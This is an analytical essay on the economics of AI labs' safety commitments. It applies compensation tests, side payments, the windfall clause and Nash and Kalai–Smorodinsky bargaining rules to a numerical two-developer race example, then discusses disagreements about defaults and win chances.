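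Hicks later defended the test, according to HET Website, by arguing that if a society applies it consistently, those who lose from one change will gain from others, and in the long run everybody may be better off. Little replied that nothing guarantees this. Such an outcome seems especially doubtful for AI developers, because a series of caps on capability would hurt the leader every time, and a company that fails after the first commitment can't benefit from later ones.

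### When each state beats the other

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that Kaldor's test can contradict itself. His example has two people and two goods. In a version for AI developers, the people become a leader and a follower, and the goods become computing capacity and release slots. Each slot permits the launch of one frontier model a year. Without the commitment, the leader holds two units of computing capacity and the follower holds one slot. With it, the leader holds one unit and the follower holds two slots. Each developer prefers one of each good to two of the kind it holds.

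| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 2 units | 1 slot |
| No commitment, and the leader gives away a unit | 1 unit | 1 unit, 1 slot |
| Commitment | 1 unit | 2 slots |
| Commitment, and the follower gives away a slot | 1 unit, 1 slot | 1 slot |

Suppose the developers have no commitment and consider adopting one. The leader would lose a unit and the follower would gain a slot. If the follower gave this slot to the leader, the leader would have one of each, which it prefers to its original two units, and the follower would have one slot, as before. This is a weak Pareto improvement, so the commitment passes. If slots were divisible, the follower could keep a small part of the second one, and both would gain.

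Now suppose the commitment is in force and the developers consider repealing it. Repeal would give the leader another unit and take a slot from the follower. If the leader gave its extra unit to the follower, the follower would have one of each, which it prefers to two slots, and the leader would have one unit, as it did under the commitment. So repeal also passes the test, and anyone who followed it would adopt the commitment, repeal it and adopt it again.

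Reversals like this can happen when a change increases the total amount of one good and reduces that of another, but not when there is only one good, which is why the dollar example gave a clear answer. Safety commitments are quite likely to have mixed effects, since they may limit computing capacity while making it easier to get a model approved. According to *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, lawyers and philosophers have used the possibility of reversals to question the whole practice of cost-benefit analysis.

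Scitovsky's remedy was a double test. A change counts as an improvement only if redistribution after it could make everybody better off than before, and redistribution without it could not make everybody better off than the change would. In the example, neither the commitment nor its repeal passes, so the test avoids the contradiction but does not determine which is better.

The double test is also not transitive, as Gorman (1955) proved. Developers could move from no rules to audits, and then from audits to a speed limit, with each step passing the test, even if a direct move from no rules to the speed limit would fail it. This matters for agreements that developers build in stages, as Amodei proposes.

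Paul Samuelson objected that the result depends on how the goods are divided at the start, so two states with the same totals can get different results if they differ in who holds what. He wanted to compare all the divisions each state makes possible. For any division under the old arrangement, there must be some division under the new one that everybody prefers. Catch-up meets this standard in the dollar example, because for any division of $9.0 billion, some division of $12.6 billion gives everybody more. In the example with computing capacity and slots, neither state meets it. The standard is so strict that many reasonable changes would fail it.

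### Compensation that somebody pays

If the follower actually pays the leader $3 billion a year after catching up, the leader's expected profit is $9.0 billion (0.90 × $10 billion) and the follower's is $3.6 billion. Both figures are higher than in a race, so both developers actually gain, rather than one gaining enough that it could compensate the other. Each developer needs to judge only its own position, and the puzzles about hypothetical redistribution no longer matter.

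Developers could make side payments in cash, computing capacity, licenses to models or patented methods, or promised shares of future winnings. In the two-developer example, a promised share could make even the leader pause benefit both developers. Suppose that the prize for leading is money, that each developer values a share of it in proportion, and that the follower promises the leader a fixed share of the prize if the follower wins. The pause still lowers the leader's chance of winning, but the leader now also benefits from the follower's success. Overall, the leader gains from the pause if the share is above 7 percent, and the follower gains if it is below 68 percent.

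**The windfall clause.** A winner's pledge to donate part of its windfall gives the losers nothing directly, so it compensates them only to the extent that they care about the causes it funds. The pledge also improves safety, which makes up for much of this shortfall. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead both gain, on average, from pledging the entire prize if they value the donations at least 60 percent as much as keeping the prize themselves.

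A leader that knows its position may gain too. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas imply that a pledge of about 80 percent would make the winner fully safe and raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.30 to 0.68.

Bova and colleagues seem too optimistic in concluding that firms that sign early will rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. A leader that is far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway gets no extra safety from the clause and loses part of its prize. In their main example, where capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2 and enmity is 0.5, this is true whenever the lead is at least 0.5, which happens 56 percent of the time. (This percentage is calculated from the model's assumptions and does not appear in the paper.) Firms still gain from signing before they know who is ahead, but someone must then be able to make the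 winner honor the agreement.

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the unusual promise that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Here the developer that falls behind bears the loss and gets no money in return. A follower that values only leading, like the one in the two-developer example, would never keep such a pledge, since its payoff would drop from 0.18 to zero. But suppose it also values a safe victory by its rival, and its help makes the rival certain to win and raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 0.60 to 0.95. It then gains from helping if the rival's safe victory is worth more than about a third as much to it as its own. The pledge is therefore rational for a developer that mainly wants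 AI to go well.

OpenAI can also easily escape this commitment, because it decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close the rival is to success, and companies tend to think highly of their own caution. The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, so a rival that slows down today can hardly count on help later.

### Why payments can fail

A follower that has promised to pay after catching up has little reason to do so once it has caught up. If the follower promises $5 billion a year, the leader will agree only if it thinks there is at least a 20 percent chance of getting the money. If the follower pays in advance, the leader could take the money and race anyway. The follower could instead pay in instalments as evaluators confirm each stage of the slowdown, or deposit the money with a third party. These methods work for cash and computing capacity, but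 much less well for a share of a windfall, because the winner of a race to AGI might be too powerful for a court to control.

Paying a competitor to slow down looks like the kind of deal that antitrust authorities exist to prevent. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug company may violate antitrust law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper generic version. Developers would argue that their purpose is safety, but that may not satisfy a court if customers end up with higher prices or worse products. Profit sharing is also suspect, because a company that receives part of its rival's profits has less reason to undercut it. Developers might need a law that permits such payments, or a public body that makes them.

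If the leader takes its compensation in computing capacity, it can use the capacity to train its next model sooner. In the dollar example, if the aid lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe below about 0.64, the developers' total expected profit falls below the $9.0 billion they would expect in a race, so no payment can leave both better off. Requiring the leader to use the new capacity only to serve customers doesn't solve the problem, because it can move its existing capacity from customers to training. Cash and assistance under OpenAI's charter have the same drawback. A payment is safer if it comes with a limit on the recipient's total training, whatever the source of the capacity.

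### An intermediary that charges a fee

In a theoretical paper from June, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes to finance safety research from deals between rivals. An intermediary finds pairs of laboratories that could profitably share computing capacity, data or research findings that don't bear directly on their rivalry. The two laboratories split the gain equally. They also pay a fee equal to the extra damage the deal is expected to cause, and the intermediary spends the fee on alignment research. Taking part is voluntary, and no laboratory promises to slow down.

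The deals cause damage by giving laboratories more resources, which makes them ready to launch sooner and leaves less time for safety research. The model builds on Tan's work on laboratories that launch at an expected loss because they fear being second. Kapelko hopes that the fees will pay for enough research to make a launch safe before any laboratory reaches that point.

A deal raises the combined value of the two laboratories' projects by a fraction *k* − 1. The fee is

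λ*e*^(−λτ) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1) / μ,

where *D* is the damage from an unsafe launch, λ is the rate at which safety research pays off, τ is the time available for it before launch, and μ is the growth rate of the projects' value. The last factor measures how much sooner launches happen because of the deal, and λ*e*^(−λτ) is the safety lost for each year of lost time.

Kapelko's working hypothesis is that, for large laboratories, the gain from a deal far exceeds any reasonable fee. The formula gives little support for this, because the gain and the fee are both proportional to *k* − 1, so a more profitable deal has a proportionally higher fee. Whether a deal is worthwhile depends on how *D* compares with the value of the laboratories.

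With invented values of λ = 0.2 a year, τ = 5 years and μ = 25 percent a year, the fee takes up the whole gain if *D* is about 1.7 times the laboratories' combined value. Two laboratories together worth $2 trillion would make no deals if an unsafe launch would cost more than $3.4 trillion, or roughly 3 percent of the world economy's annual output. People who fear an AI catastrophe usually have far greater losses in mind. A correctly calculated fee would then stop the deals altogether, which may be for the best, but it would raise no money for research. If the intermediary charged less, it would be subsidizing a faster race. Kapelko wants the participants to vote on the fee, and they would profit from setting it too low.

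Laboratories would use the intermediary only if its fee were lower than the cost of arranging a deal themselves. Kapelko assumes that this cost is high, because rivals have to find complementary assets, agree on who owns the results, draw up contracts without revealing secrets and check that both sides comply. This is plausible for data and research findings, but less so for computing capacity, which Google has sold to Anthropic for years although the two compete. Once the intermediary has introduced two laboratories, they could also make their next deal without it. Kapelko would exclude any laboratory caught doing this, which would deter them if breaches came to light and the laboratories expected many more deals.

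An equal split of the gain leaves the two laboratories' relative positions unchanged only if they are worth the same. Suppose one is worth $900 billion and the other $100 billion, and a deal adds 5 percent to the total. Before the fee, each gains $25 billion, and the ratio of their values falls from 9:1 to 7.4:1. In Kapelko's model, a laboratory accepts any deal whose gain exceeds the fee, regardless of what its rival gains, but a leader that worried about its position might refuse. Dividing the gain in proportion to the laboratories' values would keep the ratio at 9:1, but the follower would get only a tenth of the gain.

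**Does the money buy safety?** Kapelko stresses that some research meant for safety also makes AI more capable. In a simplified version of the model, if the share of work that leaks in this way exceeds a critical level, safety research loses the race against capability however many deals are made. In a stricter version, which counts safety as it accumulates, any leakage makes a very large number of deals counterproductive. Quadrupling the number of deals halves the time the safety research needs, but once there are enough deals, it also cuts the time until a laboratory is ready to launch to nearly a quarter, because the leaked work speeds up capability. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, but concedes that there is no accepted way to separate safety from capability in interpretability research, which studies how models work internally.

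Kapelko calls the mechanism a Pareto improvement on the status quo, arguing that it would allocate research money at least as well as existing funders do. This argument considers only how the money is spent. The deals that raise the money also bring launches forward and can leave a laboratory outside the deal further behind its rivals. Elsewhere in the paper, Kapelko describes a well-funded intermediary with too much leakage as strictly worse than doing nothing.

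## Bargaining rules that need no comparison of utilities

In the two-developer example, a commitment that raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 0.60 to 0.90 is better than racing for both developers as long as it leaves the leader's chance of winning between 0.467 and 0.80. Within that range, the leader prefers a higher value and the other developer a lower one, and adding up their payoffs can't determine which value to choose. A bargaining rule is a formula that picks one outcome from such a range. Some of these rules pick the same outcome whatever unit each developer's payoffs are measured in.

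### Nash's axioms and the product formula

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described a negotiation by the set of payoff pairs the parties can reach by agreement, including agreements to draw lots, and by the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they get if talks fail. In the example, the disagreement point is the race, with 0.42 for the leader and 0.18 for the follower.

Nash then required four things of a rule, now known as his axioms:

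1. *Efficiency.* The rule never picks an outcome if both parties could do better.
2. *Symmetry.* If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
3. *Scale invariance.* Multiplying one party's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which outcome the rule picks.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the rule still picks it.

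Only one rule satisfies all four. Writing *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the disagreement payoffs, it picks the outcome with the largest product of gains,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

among those that leave neither party worse off than if talks failed.

With survival at 0.90, the leader's gain is 0.90*w* − 0.42 and the follower's is 0.90(1 − *w*) − 0.18, where *w* is the leader's odds. The gains always add up to 0.30, so their product is largest when each developer gains 0.15. The leader then gets 0.57 and the follower gets 0.33, with the leader's odds at 0.633. The developers could reach this split with a slowdown in which the follower closes part of the gap, or with a lottery that has a two-thirds chance of an equal slowdown and a one-third chance of catch-up.

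Tripling all of the follower's payoffs triples its gain at every value of *w*. Every product of gains therefore triples too, and the same *w* still gives the largest one. Adding a constant to the follower's payoffs doesn't change its gains, because the constant is also added to its disagreement payoff and cancels.

The rule picks the point where shifting a little of the odds from one developer to the other would raise one's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. At 0.633, moving one percentage point of odds to the leader would raise its gain by 6 percent and lower the follower's by 6 percent. At an equal slowdown, moving a point to the follower would lower the leader's gain by about 4 percent and raise the follower's by 10 percent. Each percentage is relative to the developer's own gain and has no unit, so the rule doesn't require a common scale for the two developers' utilities.

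The axioms are enough to derive the answer. If we measure each gain in units of 0.15, the gains add up to 2 and the developers' positions are interchangeable, so efficiency and symmetry give each developer exactly 1. Scale invariance lets us convert this back to the original units. Nash's proof does the same for less regular cases. Nash rescales payoffs so that the pair with the largest product has gains of 1 and 1, so no feasible pair can add up to more than 2. Efficiency and symmetry would pick (1, 1) from a larger, symmetrical set that contains all the feasible pairs, and by independence, removing the extra pairs doesn't change that choice.

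Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argued that bargaining itself makes utility differences comparable, because the parties have to decide how badly they want things as well as what they want. He accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if it is both equitable and efficient under some scaling of the utilities. Nash's outcome meets this condition under the scaling that turns both gains into 1. But Nash's rule produces that scaling rather than assuming it, so the scaling is not evidence that a gain of 0.15 benefits the follower as much as the leader.

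If payoffs are proportional to money and the parties can pay each other, Nash's rule gives them equal gains from the deal. In the earlier example, the follower catches up and pays the leader $3 billion a year. That payment happens to satisfy the rule, since each then expects $1.8 billion a year more than in a race.

### Equal gains and equal shares of the best possible gain

The equal-gains rule gives both parties the same increase over their disagreement payoffs. At first it gives the same result as Nash's rule, with the leader's odds at 0.633. If we triple the follower's payoffs, the leader's odds rise to 0.717. In the old units, the leader now gains 0.225 and the follower 0.075, which becomes 0.225 after tripling. Neither developer's preferences have changed, so the rule must be treating a unit of one developer's payoff as worth a unit of the other's. An early study of such rules, Kalai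 (1977), is titled *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations: Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a different rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its own maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's maximum gain is the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than if talks failed. These fractions don't depend on the units of utility, so this rule is scale-invariant too.

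In the example, each developer's maximum gain is 0.30, each gets half of it, and the answer is again 0.633. Now suppose the commitment allows the follower to catch up with the leader but not overtake it, so the follower's odds cannot exceed 0.50. The follower's maximum gain falls to 0.27, while the leader's stays at 0.30. The rule gives each developer about 53 percent of its maximum gain, and the leader's odds rise to about 0.642. Nash's rule still gives 0.633, because that outcome is still available.

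| Rule | Leader's odds | With the follower's payoffs tripled | With the follower's odds capped at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.642 |
| Equal gains | 0.633 | 0.717 | 0.633 |

### The case for and against independence

Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule share the first three axioms, so the choice between them depends on whether one accepts independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash defended this axiom by arguing that if two parties would consider an outcome fair, they should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue certain other outcomes, and that this promise gives them no reason to change their minds.

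The axiom also keeps negotiators from fighting over options that nobody will choose. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a clause against overtaking raises the leader's odds by almost a percentage point, even though the follower was never going to get odds above 0.367. This gives the leader a reason to press for the clause and the follower a reason to resist it.

Kıbrıs (2004) reports in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that the axiom makes a rule too insensitive to what the parties could have had. Their objection has some force in the example. Before the cap, each developer gave up 16.7 percentage points of odds relative to its best case. After the cap, the leader still gives up 16.7 points, but the follower gives up only 13.3. If a fair deal means similar concessions, the follower should concede a little more.

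A more damaging objection is that new opportunities can hurt a party under Nash's rule. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which enlarging the set of feasible payoffs leaves one party with less. The same could happen to developers. Measure each one's gain as a percentage of its maximum, and suppose that the best balanced deal gives each 75 percent. A new verification method then allows a deal that gives the leader 100 percent and the follower 70. Nash's rule selects the new deal, since 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. The follower's gain falls from 75 to 70 percent, even though the most it could get for any given gain to the leader is at least as high as before. A follower that expected to bargain under Nash's rule would therefore have a reason to oppose the verification method. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give each developer about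 77 percent, through a lottery between the new deal and the follower's favourite.

This advantage is limited, because lifting the cap on the follower's odds also adds options, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule it moves the leader from 0.642 back to 0.633. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) reviews the proofs that adding options never makes a party worse off under the equal-gains rule but sometimes does under the other two rules. Developers who want that guarantee have to use the equal-gains rule, which requires comparing utilities.

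Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* also derives Nash's rule, but replaces the disputed axiom with the Suppes–Sen principle. This principle rejects an outcome if another outcome, with the parties' payoffs swapped, would be better for everybody. Swapping payoffs normally requires a common unit, but Mariotti combines the principle with scale invariance, so an outcome has to pass this test in every choice of units.

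An equal slowdown, with gains of 0.21 and 0.09, fails this test. If each unit of the leader's payoff counts as 0.65, these gains become about 0.137 and 0.090. Nash's outcome has gains of 0.098 and 0.150 in the same units, and swapping them gives 0.150 and 0.098, so both developers gain more than under the equal slowdown. Any outcome fails the test in some choice of units if another outcome has a larger product of gains. People who find the Suppes–Sen principle attractive therefore have a reason to use Nash's rule, although they may doubt that the principle should apply in units that nobody thinks are right.

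*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) uses a weaker form of the axiom to derive a family of rules between the two. These rules still multiply gains, but they give the parties weights that depend on the bargaining problem.

### When only the rankings are known

These rules all need cardinal utility, so whoever applies them has to know how each developer ranks gambles. Shapley showed that no satisfactory rule for two parties can avoid this requirement.

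Kıbrıs's survey gives a version of the argument that fits the example. Let *x* be the leader's gain as a share of its maximum, so that the follower's share is *y* = 1 − *x*. An even-handed rule picks *x* = 0.5, which means odds of 0.633. Suppose we replace the leader's number with √*x* and the follower's with 1 − √(1 − *y*). Both changes leave each developer's ranking of outcomes the same. The follower's new number equals 1 − √*x*, so the two numbers again add up to 1. In terms of the numbers alone, the problem is the same as before, so the rule has to pick 0.5 for each developer again. But √*x* is 0.5 when *x* is 0.25, which means odds of 0.55, so the rule has picked two different commitments for the same pair of developers with the same rankings.

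Safra and Samet (2004), in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players*, list the only four answers that are consistent with every relabelling of this kind: talks fail, the leader takes the whole gain, the follower takes the whole gain, or both take the whole gain at once, which is impossible. Therefore, no rule that uses only rankings is both efficient and even-handed between two parties.

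The result assumes a continuous range of options. According to Kıbrıs's survey, many rules can work from rankings when the list of options is finite. One is to pick the middle option. If two developers are choosing among leader's odds of 0.50, 0.633 and 0.70, the middle is 0.633. Adding 0.55 and 0.60 to the list changes the middle to 0.60, so whoever writes the list has considerable influence over the outcome.

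With three or more parties, the impossibility disappears. Shapley found a construction for three that is efficient and symmetric and uses only rankings. If three developers have a gain of 1 to divide and one gets nothing, the other two can have 1/2 each. The construction then takes 1/2 as the new reference point for all three, although they cannot all have that much at once. If one of them gets 1/2, the other two can have 1/4 each. Repeating the step gives 3/8, then 5/16, and the values converge to 1/3. Each step depends only on which payoffs are just feasible when one party is held at its reference point, and this does not change under any relabelling that preserves the rankings.

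Safra and Samet extended the construction to more than three parties. It does not satisfy all of Nash's axioms, because no rule based on rankings can satisfy his other three. But Kıbrıs's 2004 paper shows that for three parties it is the only such rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a weaker form of independence.

A pact among the five American frontier developers could therefore rest on rankings alone, whereas a pact between two of them could not. This result shows that an even-handed choice does not always require cardinal utility, although it is hard to imagine executives settling their companies' futures by a sequence of hypothetical reference points.

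### Building a lead before the talks

Every rule so far starts from the disagreement point, and developers can influence it. If their odds in a race were equal, each would have a disagreement payoff of 0.30, and Nash's rule would give each 0.45. The leader's better odds in a race are worth another 0.12 to it after an agreement. In this example, the leader's odds under Nash's rule are

0.5 + (*s* / *s*′) × (*w* − 0.5),

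where *w* is its odds in a race and *s* and *s*′ are the survival chances without and with the commitment. At 0.60 and 0.90, each percentage point of odds that a developer adds before the talks is still worth two-thirds of a point afterwards. The rule narrows the leader's advantage, and narrows it more the more dangerous the race is, but building a lead still pays.

A developer can gain by cutting corners on safety before the talks, even if this leaves it worse off should the talks fail. Suppose the leader does so, raising its chance of winning a race from 0.70 to 0.80 but lowering the chance of survival from 0.60 to 0.50. Its disagreement payoff falls from 0.42 to 0.40, and the follower's falls from 0.18 to 0.10. Under Nash's rule, the leader now gets 0.60 instead of 0.57, because its share depends on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. A developer therefore gains by lowering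 its rival's disagreement payoff more than its own. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory to situations like this, in which the parties can make threats.

The follower can also threaten to make the race more dangerous for both developers without changing their odds of winning. If it lowers survival to 0.50, for example, the leader's advantage in the race is worth less, and the follower's payoff from an agreement rises from 0.33 to 0.35. Both tactics help only if the talks succeed. If the talks fail, the developers are left with a more dangerous race.

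Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, treats it as intuitive that a party's payoff should rise when its own fallback improves and the other's does not. That is reasonable if the fallback reflects talent or past investment, but harder to accept if the developer improved it by taking risks with other people's safety or in anticipation of the talks. The parties could try to remove the incentive to do this by bargaining from their positions on some earlier date, but they would need to agree on what those positions were, and they may well not.

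**Agreements in stages.** An early agreement can also move the disagreement point. Suppose the developers first agree only to audits, which gives the leader 0.49 and the follower 0.21, and later bargain over a slowdown with those payoffs as the new disagreement point. Nash's rule then gives the leader 0.59 and odds of about 0.656, compared with 0.57 and 0.633 if they had bargained over everything at once. The follower gains from the audits at first but ends up with 0.02 less than it would have received from a single bargain.

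Developers who plan to agree step by step would benefit from a rule that gave the same result either way, but such a rule might require comparing their utilities. Myerson (1977) proved in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* that a rule for two parties must equalize gains in some utility scales if it meets four conditions, one of which concerns sequences of bargaining problems. Even equalizing gains would not fully help here, because the audits in the example fix the odds at 0.70 and 0.30, which does not divide the gain from audits equally.

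### Predicting deals, judging them and choosing consistently

Nash made two different claims about his solution, that it gives what rational parties should expect to gain and that it represents a "fair bargain". Kıbrıs's survey explains that a bargaining rule can describe how negotiations end, in which case real negotiations can contradict it, or advise the parties as an arbitrator would, in which case it has to be useful and acceptable to them.

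Nash's rule has some support as a prediction from models that specify the parties' moves. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that when two parties take turns making offers until one accepts, the outcome approaches Nash's as the parties become more patient. In a model by Eric van Damme, each party names the bargaining rule it prefers and a procedure resolves any conflict. In equilibrium, both name Nash's. But the predicted outcome depends on the details of the game. *Nash Demand Game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* describes a game in which each party demands a payoff and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is the most robust equilibrium.

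The prediction also assumes that the parties know each other's preferences and, in Nash's words, have "equality of bargaining skill". If they differ in bargaining power, economists use a weighted version of the formula, which raises each party's gain to a power equal to its weight before multiplying. Weights of 0.7 for the leader and 0.3 for the follower give an equal slowdown, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give catch-up. Any efficient division in which both gain can be produced by some set of weights, so the formula cannot predict the outcome until someone measures the weights independently. Giving the leader a larger weight because it is ahead would count its lead twice, since the disagreement point already includes it.

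Negotiators can also argue about which rule to use. Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation over how to split a saving of $5 million with a partner 2,000 times as large, and notes that when two perspectives lead to different outcomes, each side picks the one that favours it. In the example with the cap, the leader would therefore argue for Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

Nash's rule has a serious weakness as a standard of fairness, because it gives less to a party that minds risk more. Suppose that two developers have a certain gain of $3.6 billion to divide. If each developer's utility is proportional to the money it receives, each gets $1.8 billion. If the follower is short of cash and its utility is instead the square root of the amount, the rule gives it $1.2 billion and the leader $2.4 billion. Bargaining may work this way, but few people would call it fair to give less to the developer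 that most needs a deal. The rule also rewards bluffing, because a developer gets more by pretending to mind risk less than it does.

Hostility has a similar effect. If the leader subtracts half of the follower's payoff from its own and the follower is not hostile, Nash's rule raises the leader's odds from 0.633 to 0.689. If both are equally hostile, the odds stay at 0.633, as long as each gives its rival's payoff less weight than its own.

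Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, complain that hardly anybody uses Nash's rule in real negotiations, partly because a product of two utilities has no clear meaning. They also note that if two risk-neutral parties bargain over a prize worth one euro to the first, the rule divides it the same way whether it is worth one euro or a thousand to the second. This follows from scale invariance. Without a way to compare developers' gains, a rule can't give more to the developer that needs them more.

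They offer a more modest interpretation, in which a mediator proposes a deal without knowing how much each side will insist on and wants to maximize the chance that both accept. If their decisions are independent, that chance is the product of two probabilities. Suppose each developer's chance of accepting rises in proportion to its gain, from zero at its race payoff to certainty at its best deal. The chance that both accept is then 21 percent for an equal slowdown, 9 percent for catch-up, and 25 percent for odds of 0.633. The mediator could explain choosing the deal with the highest chance without telling either side that one developer's gain matters more. However, the independence assumption may fail, because a serious accident at one laboratory could make both developers more willing to sign at the same time.

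All these rules depend only on payoffs, so they treat negotiations with the same payoffs identically, whether the developers are bargaining over audits, computing power or release dates. An arbitrator might want to treat them differently, for instance by refusing to let safety testing serve as a bargaining chip. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, restates Nash's axioms for actual goods and lotteries over them, and finds that they still single out Nash's rule if the outcome also does not depend on the parties' preferences over things they cannot have. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a similar result holds only if the bargaining may involve more than one good.

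## When developers disagree about the default or about their chances

Whether a commitment is an improvement depends on the default, meaning what would happen without it. In the two-developer example, the default has mostly been a race worth 0.42 to the leader and 0.18 to the follower, and both developers accepted those numbers. Real developers may disagree about what the default is, or about their chances in the same race.

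### Four possible defaults

Suppose that if today's pace lasted, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be 0.80 and the leader's chance of winning would be 0.60. Both developers expect the pace to quicken and the lead to grow, as in the example's forecast race. If they start talks that collapse, they may trust each other less and race harder, which would lower the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to 0.50. Or a legislature may slow both of them down whatever they agree to, in which case the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be 0.80 and the leader's chance of winning would be 0.70.

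| Default | Leader | Follower | Equal slowdown (0.63, 0.27) | Catch-up (0.45, 0.45) | Leader pause (0.38, 0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace continues | 0.48 | 0.32 | Follower loses | Leader loses | Leader loses |
| Forecast race | 0.42 | 0.18 | Both gain | Both gain | Leader loses |
| Race after talks collapse | 0.35 | 0.15 | Both gain | Both gain | Both gain |
| Regulation | 0.56 | 0.24 | Both gain | Leader loses | Leader loses |

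Catch-up passes the Pareto test against the forecast race and fails it against regulation, although catch-up itself is the same in both cases.

Today's position is usually the wrong default, even though it is the easiest to check, because refusing to sign does not preserve it. The follower would get 0.27 from an equal slowdown and 0.32 if today's pace continued, but without an agreement the developers would race, and the follower would get only 0.18.

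A developer that is already negotiating compares a deal with the collapse of the talks. The leader would then accept even the leader pause, which gives it 0.38, because it would get only 0.35 if the talks collapsed. It would have had 0.42 if nobody had proposed talks. Its signature therefore shows only that it prefers the deal to a collapse. A leader that foresaw this might refuse to start talks.

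Regulation is rarely certain. If the leader thinks a law will come with probability *r*, its default is worth 0.42 + 0.14*r*, and it accepts catch-up only if *r* is below about 0.21. Two companies that agree about the race can therefore disagree about a commitment because they differ on how likely Congress is to act. A commitment can also change *r*. If developers agree to audits only, and this persuades lawmakers not to act, the developers end up with 0.49 and 0.21, which is better for both than the race but worse than the 0.56 and 0.24 they would have had under the law.

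### When each developer expects to win

Developers can agree on the default and still disagree about what it would bring. Suppose two developers each put their own chance of winning the race at 0.80. With a 0.60 chance of survival, each expects 0.48 from the race, so both reject catch-up, which is worth 0.45 to each. Their estimated chances of winning add up to 1.6, so at least one of them is wrong. If either developer's true chance is between 0.25 and 0.75, both would have gained by signing.

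When a commitment raises the chance of survival from 0.60 to 0.90, each of two developers wants to keep at least two-thirds of the chance of winning it expects in a race. They can divide the chances in a way that satisfies both only if the chances they expect add up to no more than 1.5 (0.90 divided by 0.60). Two developers that each expected a 0.74 chance would just about accept catch-up, so a large gain in safety can make up for some overconfidence. With audits that raise survival only to 0.70, the limit is about 1.17.

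These limits apply to agreements that settle each developer's chance of winning. An equal slowdown leaves the contest open. A developer that puts its chance of winning at 0.80 either way expects a payoff of 0.72 from the slowdown and 0.48 from the race. Two overconfident developers can both sign, because an equal slowdown multiplies each one's expected payoff by 1.5 whatever chance it gives itself.

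Developers' statements about their chances are poor evidence of what they believe. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that parties may claim to expect the outcome they want in order to make the other side give way.

Sincere confidence can be just as harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two people whose AI assistants have to agree on one of three meeting times. Slot 1 is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get nothing. The assistants are programs that can read each other's code. Each person thinks the other has probably sent a program that requests its owner's favourite slot but accepts the other person's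 favourite if the opposing program always insists on it. The best response to such a program is one that always insists, so both people send one and the meeting never happens. Two developers that each insisted on their own audit standard could fail to agree in the same way.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Incompatible beliefs can also produce agreements. Suppose two evenly matched developers consider replacing their internal reviews with a shared but less demanding certificate. Both know that this would lower the probability of survival from 0.60 to 0.55. But each expects to get its models certified faster than its rival, and so believes its own chance of winning would rise from 0.50 to 0.70. Each signs because 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.385 is greater than 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30.

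By the usual definition this is a strict Pareto improvement, since each developer prefers the certificate. But a developer gains only if its probability rises to at least 0.545, and two such probabilities add up to at least 1.09, which is more than 1. So under any belief the developers could share, at least one of them loses, and both lose if their probabilities stay equal.

The philosopher Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for this kind of agreement, in which people agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some hope the bridge will bring in so many foreign goods and techniques that the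 old way of life disappears. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should give their unanimity no weight.

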